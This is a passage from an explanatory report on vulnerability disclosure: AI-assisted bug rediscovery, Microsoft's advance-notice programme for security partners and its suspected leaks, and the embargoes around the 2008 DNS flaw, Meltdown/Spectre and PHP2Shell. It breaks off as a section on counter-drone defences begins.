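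Experiments support Bachmeyer's advice for some flaws more than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheap models, five of them open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), could find flaws that AI systems had found before. The models worked from the vulnerable source code. Four runs of one model found 12 to 20 more flaws on average than a single run, and splitting the four runs among different models found still more. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six harder bugs connected with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in five of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none.

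Real attackers would have to choose where to look, whereas these tests partly made that choice for them. But real attackers could also make many more than three attempts at each bug. The tests and the mailing-list reports mostly concern code that anyone can read, unlike Windows code. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack did not noticeably change. Their data would not reveal an attacker who found a flaw with AI and used it quietly.

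Bagnall also pointed out that AI makes it easier to write an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Users therefore have more reason to install patches simultaneously, even if there is less reason to keep flaws secret beforehand.

### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, supported Windows | NSA, by about 2012; Microsoft, by early 2017 | Patch, 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | Harm reduced, partly by the domain name |
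| WannaCry, Windows XP | The same | Free patch, 13 May 2017 | 12 May 2017 | Not fielded in time |
| NotPetya | The same | Patch, but no protection from stolen passwords | 27 June 2017 | Harm reduced at best |
| Related SMB flaw, Buckeye's targets | NSA, date unknown | Patch, 14 March 2017 | 31 March 2016 | No working countermeasure |

The date of first use in each row is for attacks on the people in that row; the NSA itself had used EternalBlue for years. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, XP users would have received the patch for free, and new Windows computers would have come with it installed. The agency would have lost intelligence whose value outsiders cannot judge. Other attackers could also have studied the patch and written their own exploits, perhaps quickly, since the group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to build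 one. But by May 2017 most of the computers that WannaCry attacked would have had the patch for years.

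## Microsoft's advance notice to antivirus and network-security companies

Two months after Microsoft patched the flaw that WannaCry exploited, many computers still lacked the update. Security companies can update their products faster, because they send the updates over the internet and nobody has to restart a computer. Since 2008, Microsoft has therefore told selected security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). One of those companies broke its secrecy agreement in 2012, and Microsoft has investigated possible leaks twice since.

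### How a signature recognises an attack

Antivirus and network-security products recognise many attacks by signature, a description of something the attack contains or does. The simplest signature is the fingerprint of a malicious file, computed with a hash function such as SHA. Changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so antivirus products also look for distinctive stretches of code. Network products check traffic against signatures and drop any message that matches.

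Suppose a file-sharing program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name, and a longer name overwrites the memory next to it. The first exploit sends a long name that begins with a particular string of characters. A signature for that string stops every copy of this exploit, but an attacker can get past it by choosing other characters. A better signature blocks any message with a name longer than 64 bytes. To write it, a security company has to know what the flaw is, which is not always clear from a captured exploit.

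The better signature can also miss an attack if the connection is encrypted and the product cannot read it, or if the attacker finds another kind of message that reaches the same faulty code. Broadening the signature to catch such variants may cause it to block legitimate traffic.

### Why the details have to come before the patch

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after its patch, because the patch has to change the faulty part. In the example, the new version would check the length of the name. In its 2008 launch announcement, carried in Global Security Mag's *Microsoft Offers Customers and Partners an Edge in Online Security*, Microsoft said that exploit code sometimes appeared within hours of an update. Security companies had been waiting for the same updates, so they started work at the same time as the attackers.

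AI has made it easier to compare code before and after a security update. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a program that Google's researchers found running on an attacker's server in November 2026. The program monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the old and new code, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. Web applications are an easy target because attackers can often read their source code.

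*The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) says that, for closed programs such as Windows, AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Childs, who works for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, gives this as the reason attackers were already using only one of the roughly 1,090 flaws Microsoft patched that month. If that is right, more of the danger now falls in the days after a patch appears, when a ready signature is most useful. Many customers are still exposed then. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026), 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates stay unpatched for more than five days.

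### Who gets the notice and what they do with it

Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. eWeek (2008) reported that under the new programme, due to start that October, partners would learn before the patches came out what conditions an attack needed and how to identify the flaw. By 2012 they received more. iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code* lists a full explanation of the flaw, instructions for triggering it, advice on detecting it and a proof-of-concept file (code that demonstrates the flaw).

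To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers. It may not make attack tools, even for legitimate testing, and it must write its own signatures instead of buying them from others. It also has to tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties. Microsoft now sorts the members into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patches | Members |
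|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose governments require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | A few partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft's own table says that all new partners start at six hours, while the text below it starts most of them at 24.

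Partners must ship what Microsoft calls active protections, which block an attack before the customer has installed the patch. A product that only raises an alarm does not qualify. Ten days after each release, partners send Microsoft comments on the data, and after 30 days they report which flaws they covered.

### Evidence that the signatures worked

Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Advisories* (2026) confirms that Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, is a member and uses the early information to write rules for Snort, its system for inspecting network traffic. Microsoft normally releases its patches at 10 a.m. Pacific time, which was 18:00 GMT on 13 January 2026. Talos sent out *Snort Subscriber Rules Update 2026-01-13* (2026) at 18:15. It could hardly have studied the patches and written the rules in fifteen minutes, so the early information probably did allow it to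 release rules that day.

The signatures covered only a small share of the flaws. Cisco Talos' *Snort Subscriber Rules Update 2026-09-08* (2026) lists rules for 36 Microsoft flaws, under 4% of the 973 that Cisco Talos (2026) counted that month, of which 113 were critical. Attackers were already exploiting two of the 973, and neither was among the 36. In November, Talos's table listed 16 of 1,095 flaws and again omitted the one that attackers were already using, which was in the email program Outlook.

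Low coverage does not mean Talos was careless. Attackers never use most flaws, and other partners may have covered the missing ones, or Talos may have covered them later or in other products. Network rules also work poorly against some flaws. Of the 36 in September, 30 let an attacker who is already inside a computer gain more control over it. Often the only sign of this on the network is the attacker's program on its way in, and the attacker can easily evade a signature for one program by using another.

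The workload has also grown. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counts more than 5,100 Microsoft patches in 2026 up to November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws. Partners with five days' notice now have ten times as many flaws to choose from, and partners with six hours' notice can read only a fraction of the descriptions carefully.

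Microsoft's own figures mostly measure activity. *Understanding Microsoft Active Protection Program*, which Microsoft wrote when it had just over 70 partners, estimated that they protected a billion customers, but that counts everyone who used the partners' products, whether or not they were attacked. In May 2019 Microsoft reported that over six months partners had sent it 430 reports of flaws and nearly 158 million threat indicators, such as malicious web addresses. None of these figures shows how many attacks early signatures stopped. The partners' 30-day reports include data from the signatures in use, so Microsoft is better placed than anyone to work that out.

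Even a count of blocked attacks would overstate the benefit of advance notice, because security companies would still write signatures without it, only hours or days later.

### The leak of 2012

On Tuesday 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, the part of Windows that lets people control a computer from a distance. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public, and that the code's details appeared to match what partners had received (Microsoft, 2012). Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, thought the leak must have happened after Microsoft sent its code to partners for their antivirus signatures (ESJ, 2012).

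In early May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, as the source of the leak and expelled it for breaching the non-disclosure agreement. The code had appeared on a Chinese-language forum, according to Burt (2012), *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. This is the only case in which Microsoft has publicly established that a partner was responsible. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, the company did not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done, so the breach may have been deliberate or careless.

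The leak probably did limited damage. The code became public after the patch, and at the time Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine. Attackers could have compared the patched and unpatched versions of Windows anyway, though the leak saved them that work.

### Suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025

The Exchange Server attacks of 2021 were far more damaging. Intruders installed backdoors on hundreds of thousands of these Microsoft email servers. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that Microsoft first heard of the flaws in early January, from a researcher at the Taiwanese company DEVCORE among others. Security companies detected attacks on 5 and 6 January. On 23 February Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to about 80 partners, two weeks before the planned patch. Attacks increased sharply in the last days of February, and Microsoft brought the patch forward to 2 March.

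The first attacks came seven weeks before the partners received the code, so the partners cannot have caused them. Microsoft investigated whether one of the partners had helped cause the second wave. Some of the tools used in that wave resembled the code, according to Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak*. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that at least five groups, all believed to be linked to China, stepped up their attacks shortly before the disclosure. About ten of the partners were Chinese.

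Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* repeats a Bloomberg report that Microsoft feared a tip-off around 18 February and had looked into at least two Chinese companies. The partners received the code five days after that date, so a tip-off then would have had to pass on something else, perhaps the news that a patch was coming. The attackers may also have acted without a leak. Nicholas Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, thought they may have guessed that their exploits would soon be useless and used them widely while they could. Nobody has publicly shown that a partner leaked information.

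The third case concerns a flaw in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. The Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025), attacks began by 7 July, the day before Microsoft released that month's patches. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cited unnamed people who said the company was investigating a possible leak from the partner programme.

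Reuters' *Microsoft probing if Chinese hackers learned SharePoint flaws through alert* (2025) points out that the July patch did not fully fix the flaw. Attackers could have found what it missed by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, which may explain the large wave of attacks later in the month but not those of 7 July. Outsiders other than Microsoft's partners also knew that SharePoint could be broken into, because the contest had shown it. ProPublica found that a Microsoft team based in China had maintained the software for years, though it reported no evidence that the team leaked anything. A leak could explain the early attacks, but there are other possible explanations.

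In July 2025 Microsoft restricted partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). It did not announce a culprit. These partners no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Windows Central reported that they would get a general written description at the same time as the patches, but Microsoft's rules now give them six hours' notice. They are still members, and in November 2026 Microsoft listed at least ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. Childs called the restriction "a positive change, if a bit late", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025).

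A written description may no longer be much safer than code. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch. The agents could read that software's code because it was open source, so a description of a Windows flaw should give less away. Withholding code also means that a company with six hours to write a signature has no code to test it against, so the signature will probably be worse and the company's customers less protected.

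### How many partners are too many?

Suppose each partner has a probability q of leaking in a given year, and that partners leak independently. Then none of n partners leaks with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The same formula applies to software makers that share a secret under an embargo, or to organisations with early access to an AI model. All the inputs in the table below are invented. Each partner has a 1% chance of leaking per year, and the biggest security companies join first, so later ones bring fewer new customers. The score is one point for each percent of customers covered, minus 50 points times the probability of a leak.

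| Partners | Customers covered | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 55 |
| 20 | 75% | 18% | 66 |
| 40 | 85% | 33% | 68 |
| 80 | 90% | 55% | 62 |

Going from 40 to 80 partners adds five points for coverage but subtracts eleven for leaks. If each partner had a 0.1% chance of leaking instead of 1%, 80 partners would score 86 and 40 would score 83. The best group size therefore depends on how likely each partner is to leak, which nobody knows.

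The record gives a rough lower limit on how often partners leak. One established leak in 18 years among some 75 partners is about 0.07% per partner per year. Including the two suspected cases raises the rate to about 0.2%. At that rate, 80 partners still score higher than 40, but only by 83 points to 81. The true rate could be higher, because a partner that quietly passed notices to a spy service might never appear in these figures.

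The chance of a leak can depend more on which companies are partners than on how many there are. If 70 of the 80 partners each have a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year and the other ten each have a 5% chance, perhaps because their government can demand what they know, the chance of at least one leak is 48% (these numbers are invented too). Without the ten, it falls to 13%. This is the case for tiers, which reduce what the riskier companies can leak without expelling them. The formula treats leaks as independent, so it overstates the total risk if one government's demand would tend to make several of the ten leak in the same year.

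### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits built from monthly patches, partners' customers | Now 6 hours to 5 days before the patch | Signatures on release day, for a small share of flaws | Sometimes within hours of the patch | Harm reduced, by an unknown amount |
| Remote Desktop flaw, Windows users | Partners, before 13 March 2012 | Patch, 13 March 2012 | Crash code public by 15 March | Patch in time for those who installed it at once |
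| Exchange flaws, server owners | Microsoft, early January 2021; partners, by 23 February | Patch, 2 March 2021 | By 5 January 2021 | No working countermeasure |
| SharePoint flaw, server owners | May 2025 | Incomplete patch, July 2025 | By 7 July 2025 | No working countermeasure |

Most partners get five days' notice or less, the shortest head start of any case so far. That can still be enough, because a signature takes hours or days to write and reaches customers almost at once. But attackers were already using the Exchange and SharePoint flaws before Microsoft released the patches, so a programme timed to the patches could not protect the first victims.

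## Secret coordination before disclosure: the 2008 DNS flaw, Meltdown and Spectre, and PHP2Shell

Microsoft's partners write signatures for patches that Microsoft has already finished. But when a flaw lies in a design that many companies share, each company has to write its own patch. If one publishes early, its patch can show attackers how to break into the others' products, so the companies agree on an embargo and a common release date.

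People who find flaws usually set a deadline for publishing them, because otherwise the maker could postpone a difficult repair indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, and another 30 for users to install the patch if the maker finishes in time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows seven. The private mailing list that warns Linux distributors allows at most 14 days of secrecy. Flaws that affect many companies can take longer. Companies prepared patches in secret for 99 days in the case of a 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system, 216 days for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, and 71 days for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the software behind most websites.

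### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address that computers use. A home computer normally sends its lookups to a resolver, a server that internet providers run for their customers. The resolver gets the address from the server responsible for the name, stores it for a while and gives it to other customers who look up the same name. An attacker who gets a false address into that store can send all those customers to a fake bank site while their browsers still show the real bank's name.

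Each question carried a random number from 0 to 65,535, and the resolver accepted the first reply that repeated it. A forger who could not see the question had to guess the number before the real answer arrived. Engineers had known about this weakness for years and tolerated it, because after a failed forgery the resolver stored the real answer and would not ask again for hours or days. In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for a forger to try as many times as necessary.

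The fix was to send each question from a random port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels on the resolver, so that a forger had to guess the port as well as the question's ID number. If an attacker can get 100 forged replies in ahead of each real answer and make ten attempts a second (both figures are invented), guessing the ID number alone takes about a minute on average. Guessing both takes about 49 days, because there are 4.2 billion combinations. With the 2,500 ports that Microsoft's patch used by default, it takes about two days.

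Random ports slowed the attack but did not prevent it. In August 2008 the Russian physicist Evgeniy Polyakov fooled a patched server in about ten hours over a fast local connection. A more complete remedy is for domain owners to sign their addresses digitally, but this requires both owners and resolver operators to adopt it, and they have been slow to do so.

Kaminsky asked Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, to help gather the people who would have to fix the flaw. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls hearing that Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software, asked Kaminsky never to mention it again on an unencrypted phone line. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March 2008. On 8 July the makers of the main DNS products released their patches together. Kaminsky announced that a serious flaw existed and begged other researchers not to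 speculate about it publicly until early August, when he planned to explain it at a conference.

The patches revealed little about the flaw. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had recommended random ports years earlier, and his own DNS software already used them, so the change looked like a general precaution. On 21 July, 13 days after the patches, the researcher Thomas Dullien published a largely correct guess about the flaw. Matasano, a security company that knew the details, then accidentally published a post confirming it. Two days later, Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, included a working exploit. By the end of the month, attackers had used the flaw on an AT&T resolver in Texas.

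Kaminsky ran a website where people could test their own resolver. The share of tests that found a vulnerable resolver fell from 86% between 8 and 13 July to 52% by about 24 July, the day after the exploit came out. These figures may overstate how widely resolvers were patched, because people who test their resolver are probably more careful than average. Austria's computer emergency team found more than two-thirds of the country's resolvers still unpatched two weeks after the patches were released. The secrecy after 8 July therefore gave a substantial minority of providers time to patch. Each provider that did protected all its customers at once, even those who knew nothing about DNS.

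### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect these traces by measuring how quickly it reads different parts of memory. Meltdown let an ordinary program use the traces to read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre let one program make another program leak its own secret data. Cloud companies were most at risk because they run many customers' programs on one machine.

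Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the processor designers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Two other teams soon found Meltdown independently, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline from August 2017 to 9 January 2018 because the repair required changes to operating systems, processors and compilers (the programs that turn source code into software).

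Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and some Linux developers knew of the flaws well before then. Smaller cloud companies such as Scaleway, OVH and Packet learned of them from the news in January and set up a group to share what they could find out. FreeBSD, a free operating system, received notice only in late December, and the related OpenBSD received none.

The embargo failed because Linux developers work in public. In the last weeks of 2017 they rushed a large change to memory handling into Linux with unusually little explanation, even though it reduced performance. On 26 December an AMD engineer suggested on a public mailing list that AMD's processors should not need the change, and gave a reason that hinted at the flaw. On 2 January The Register, a technology news site, reported that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. Google and the other researchers published their findings the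 next day, six days early.

Amazon said that by 3 January it had protected all but a small single-digit percentage of its cloud servers. The embargo gave the big cloud companies time to build a repair and install it before anyone outside knew it was needed. Companies outside the embargo started building and installing theirs on 3 January.

The Meltdown patch, which hides the operating system's memory from ordinary programs, worked but noticeably slowed some tasks. Microsoft also had to withhold it from computers whose antivirus software crashed with it, and suspended updates for some older AMD machines that would no longer start after installing them. In March the Swedish researcher Ulf Frisk found that the January patch for 64-bit Windows 7 had created a worse vulnerability, which let any program read and change the operating system's memory.

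Seven months of secrecy produced a good fix for Meltdown but only a partial one for Spectre. One form of Spectre required changes to individual programs, and another required an update to the processor's internal instructions. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing the first version of that update because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. Researchers have kept finding related flaws since, including one in 2022 that defeated a common Spectre defence on some processors. Nobody has publicly traced a theft of data to Meltdown or Spectre, although researchers published demonstration code within days of disclosure.

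Members of Congress were most concerned about who had not been warned. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had warned Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before the US government. Intel told a House committee that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team because it knew of no attacks. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2018, Art Manion of CERT/CC testified that his centre had learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Because it had no early warning, CERT/CC mistakenly advised replacing the processor in its first notice that January and had to correct it. Joyce Kim of ARM confirmed that some of the customers her company warned in 2017 were in China.

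Senator Bill Nelson thought it highly likely that the Chinese government had therefore known too. He was inferring this, since the hearing established only that Chinese companies knew. But his concern pointed to a real weakness in how the companies chose whom to tell. They told those whose engineers they needed for the repair, which left out the Department of Homeland Security, even though it was responsible for warning agencies whose computers needed the patches.

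### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language for building web pages on the server. About 70% of websites use it, including those built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes both to badly timed errors. In the first, a request that used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid. In the second, an error could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

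PHP's developers had seen the first signs two years before. In 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, one of them noticed what could go wrong when memory ran out. The security team suspected the flaw might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it. Every fix they designed had a drawback, such as breaking the many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and it repeatedly stopped and restarted work. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". No outsider had reported the problem, so no deadline applied.

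AI helped to end the delay. In 2026 the project had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and then joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme under which the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August Calif reported that attackers could use the old memory problem to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same memory problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack on 24 August. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security company's weekly bulletin, relays Wiz's account that AI models did much of the work of finding the flaws and turning them into exploits. Wiz also said that, with AI, adapting an exploit to each version of PHP was no longer a serious obstacle.

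The developers already had a warning in 2024, and the AI-assisted audits proved that the danger was real. The Foundation then made the repair its top priority and finished it in ten weeks. AI also added to the workload. Since July the security team had dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

The embargo held until shortly before the planned release on 22 October, and then broke down within a day.

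| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online |
| Later that day | PHP announces the patches and moves them forward to 21 October; half an hour later Calif posts a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
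| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that had the patch in advance, publishes software that contains it |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The earliest attempt is the hardest to interpret. Moses, of Amazon's threat intelligence team, reported that it came from a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. According to the statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, Amazon believed an attacker was responsible, but did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws or whether the attempts would have worked on a real system. An insider could have leaked the details, or somebody could have found the flaws independently, as Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had within two weeks of one another. Those three finds were not fully separate, because Calif was working under OpenAI's programme, but they show that several skilled groups were looking for flaws in the same place.

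Some of the leaks seem to have been innocent. A forum user who broke the embargo was unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif deleted its video, but copies kept circulating. The Foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

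Chainguard broke the embargo deliberately. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he decided to protect customers once exploits appeared "in the wild". The Foundation replied that it had found no working exploit in public and that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user waited. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) also rejects Lorenc's justification and calls the decision wrong. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, since they show that somebody was trying to use the flaws before 07:41. But Chainguard gained a little over six hours for its own customers by increasing the danger for everybody else. If every distributor applied the same rule, the first rumour of an attack would end any embargo.

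Moussouris sees the same elements as in 2008, with AI added. Kaminsky was the only finder and could ask a small community to keep quiet. In 2026 each new finder was another party who could leak, and an outsider with a good model needed very little help. Lorenc told The Register that after a researcher mentioned a coming PHP flaw, his team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris writes. This complicates Project Zero's policy, in place since 2025, of announcing which product a flaw affects within a week of reporting it. In 2008 the details came out 13 days after the patches, but in 2026 attackers were already making attempts four days before the patches.

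Few installations were patched in the first hours. The security company Qualys counted 199,000 out of about 156 million after 12 hours, or 0.13%. *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure* (Sugue, 2026) reports the company's estimate that more than 70% of installations may never receive a patch, mainly because they run versions that the project no longer supports. Even among the rest, fewer than one in 200 had the patch after 12 hours. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems had no patch, a large difference that probably reflects what each company can see.

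Owners had two other ways to protect themselves. Some took their websites offline until they had installed the patch. Greig reports that companies and governments did this with hundreds of sites. Others relied on their hosting company. DreamHost, for example, updated its whole network, so its customers did not have to do anything.

The attacks that followed did less harm than many had feared. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys set up to be easy targets. Another security company withdrew its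 statement that the flaws had led to a break-in at a European government agency.

In the most serious known case, researchers at the security company Dream found traces on 25 October of a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, that combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries.

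The small number of victims is weak evidence about whether the embargo worked, because most servers were still unpatched. The flaws are hard to exploit. According to one explanation quoted by Tsai, other visitors' requests to a busy server keep rearranging the memory that an attacker needs to control. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote that defenders had "lucked out" so far. Their luck may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits has built but not released an exploit that its chief executive says works against ordinary servers under load.

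A third, related flaw became public two days after the patches, before a fix was ready. PHP was still preparing one on 19 November, almost four weeks later (Arghire 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Publishing the first two flaws had led many more people to search the same code.

### Skill or luck

In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2021), Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC proposed a way to tell skill from luck over many cases. They measure luck with CERT/CC's model of six events, in which every permitted next event is equally likely.

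Take the result that an embargo is meant to secure, a fix that is ready before the public learns of the flaw. Attacks can come at any point and do not affect this comparison, so three events matter at the start. The maker may learn of the flaw, the public may learn of it, or somebody may publish an exploit, which also informs the public. Only the first keeps the fix in the race, so the chance is one in three. Once the maker knows, the next relevant event is a finished fix, public knowledge or a published exploit, and the chance is again one in three. By luck alone, the fix would therefore come first in

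1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

or about 11% of cases. Getting the fix deployed before the public learns takes a third step with the same odds, so it happens by luck in 1/27, or just under 4%.

Householder and Spring then measure skill as

(observed share − share expected by luck) / (1 − share expected by luck)

A score of 0 means no better than luck, 1 means the good order always occurs, and a negative score means worse than luck. They applied this to the 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. The fix came before public knowledge for 2,610 of them, or 97%, which gives a score of 0.96. It came before any observed attack for 2,655, or 99%. Luck would give 37.5%, so the score is 0.98. They also found evidence of skill in most of the other data they examined.

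The second score overstates Microsoft's performance, because the method counts a flaw as a success if attackers never used it or if nobody noticed them using it. The first score is more convincing, because keeping thousands of flaws out of the news until patch day takes organisation. Microsoft's figures also end when the fix is ready and do not record who installed it.

By chance alone, fixes for the DNS flaw, Meltdown and PHP2Shell would all have been ready before the public learned of the flaws about once in 729 tries. But three famous embargoes are a poor sample, and the Linux fix for Meltdown itself revealed the flaw.

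### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, customers of internet providers | Early 2008 | Random ports, 8 July 2008 | Late July 2008 | Harm reduced |
| Meltdown, large cloud companies | From June 2017 | Installed almost everywhere by 3 January 2018 | No known use | Ready, but untested |
| Meltdown and Spectre, everybody else | 3 January 2018 | Good for Meltdown, partial for Spectre | No known use | Untested |
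| PHP2Shell, supported versions | First signs 2024; proof on 11 August 2026 | Patch, 21 October 2026 | Attempts from 17 October; break-ins by 25 October | Made but barely fielded in time; little harm so far |
| PHP2Shell, unsupported versions | The same | None without moving to a newer version | The same | No working countermeasure for most |

An embargo can reliably provide a fix on or near the day of disclosure. In all three cases, most users of supported products could get at least a partial fix within a day of the announcement, even when the secret came out early. Users mostly began installing fixes that day, as they did with the patch that could have stopped WannaCry, and a longer embargo would not have changed this. It would still have left old versions of PHP unsupported, and it would have allowed more time for the secret to leak or for others to find the flaws.

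The exceptions were organisations that could install the fix on behalf of many others. Amazon protected its cloud before the Meltdown announcement because it was included in the embargo. Scaleway and OVH had comparable customers but received no notice. Including more such companies in an embargo would protect more people on the day of disclosure, but each of them could also do what Chainguard did.

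## Defences against small drones, from early exercises to Ukraine

A web host can patch thousands of servers in a few hours, but an army has to buy each drone defence, ship it to a base and train a crew to use it. The United States started its main series of counter-drone exercises in 2002. Fourteen years later the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, began dropping small bombs from hobby drones around Mosul, and the troops below had little but rifles to fire back with. In Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones, even a good defence can lose much of its effect within months.

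### What it takes to stop a drone

Defenders have to detect a drone, identify it as hostile, decide what to do and stop it. Militaries call this sequence a kill chain. Crews usually have only minutes to complete it, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time. It would stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of drones. A perfect weapon would raise that only to 73%, because the crew would still miss some drones and misjudge others. Adding a second, independent layer of the same quality as the first would instead raise it to 88%. Real layers often share a radar or a tired crew, so a second one adds less.

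Detection is often the hardest step. Air defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying aircraft. Small drones fly low and slowly, so a radar may detect one only at short range or mistake it for something else. A radar also transmits, which gives away its position. Radio receivers can locate both a drone and its pilot from the signals between them, but they cannot detect a drone that flies to a programmed point by itself. Ukraine has fixed microphones to mobile phone towers to pick up the engine noise of Russian attack drones. The microphones are cheap, but their range is short and other noise interferes.

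| Means | How it stops a drone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Drowns out the pilot's signal or satellite navigation | Useless if the drone needs neither |
| Gun | Hits it with bullets or shells | Short range |
| Missile | Destroys it at long range | Often costs far more than the drone |
| Interceptor drone | Rams it or explodes beside it | Must be fast enough to catch it |
| Laser | Burns it | Needs a clear line of sight; few in service |
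| High-power microwaves | Disrupt or damage its electronics | Few in service |

Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwaves the best technology against large swarms, since they don't use up interceptors.

### What the Black Dart exercises found

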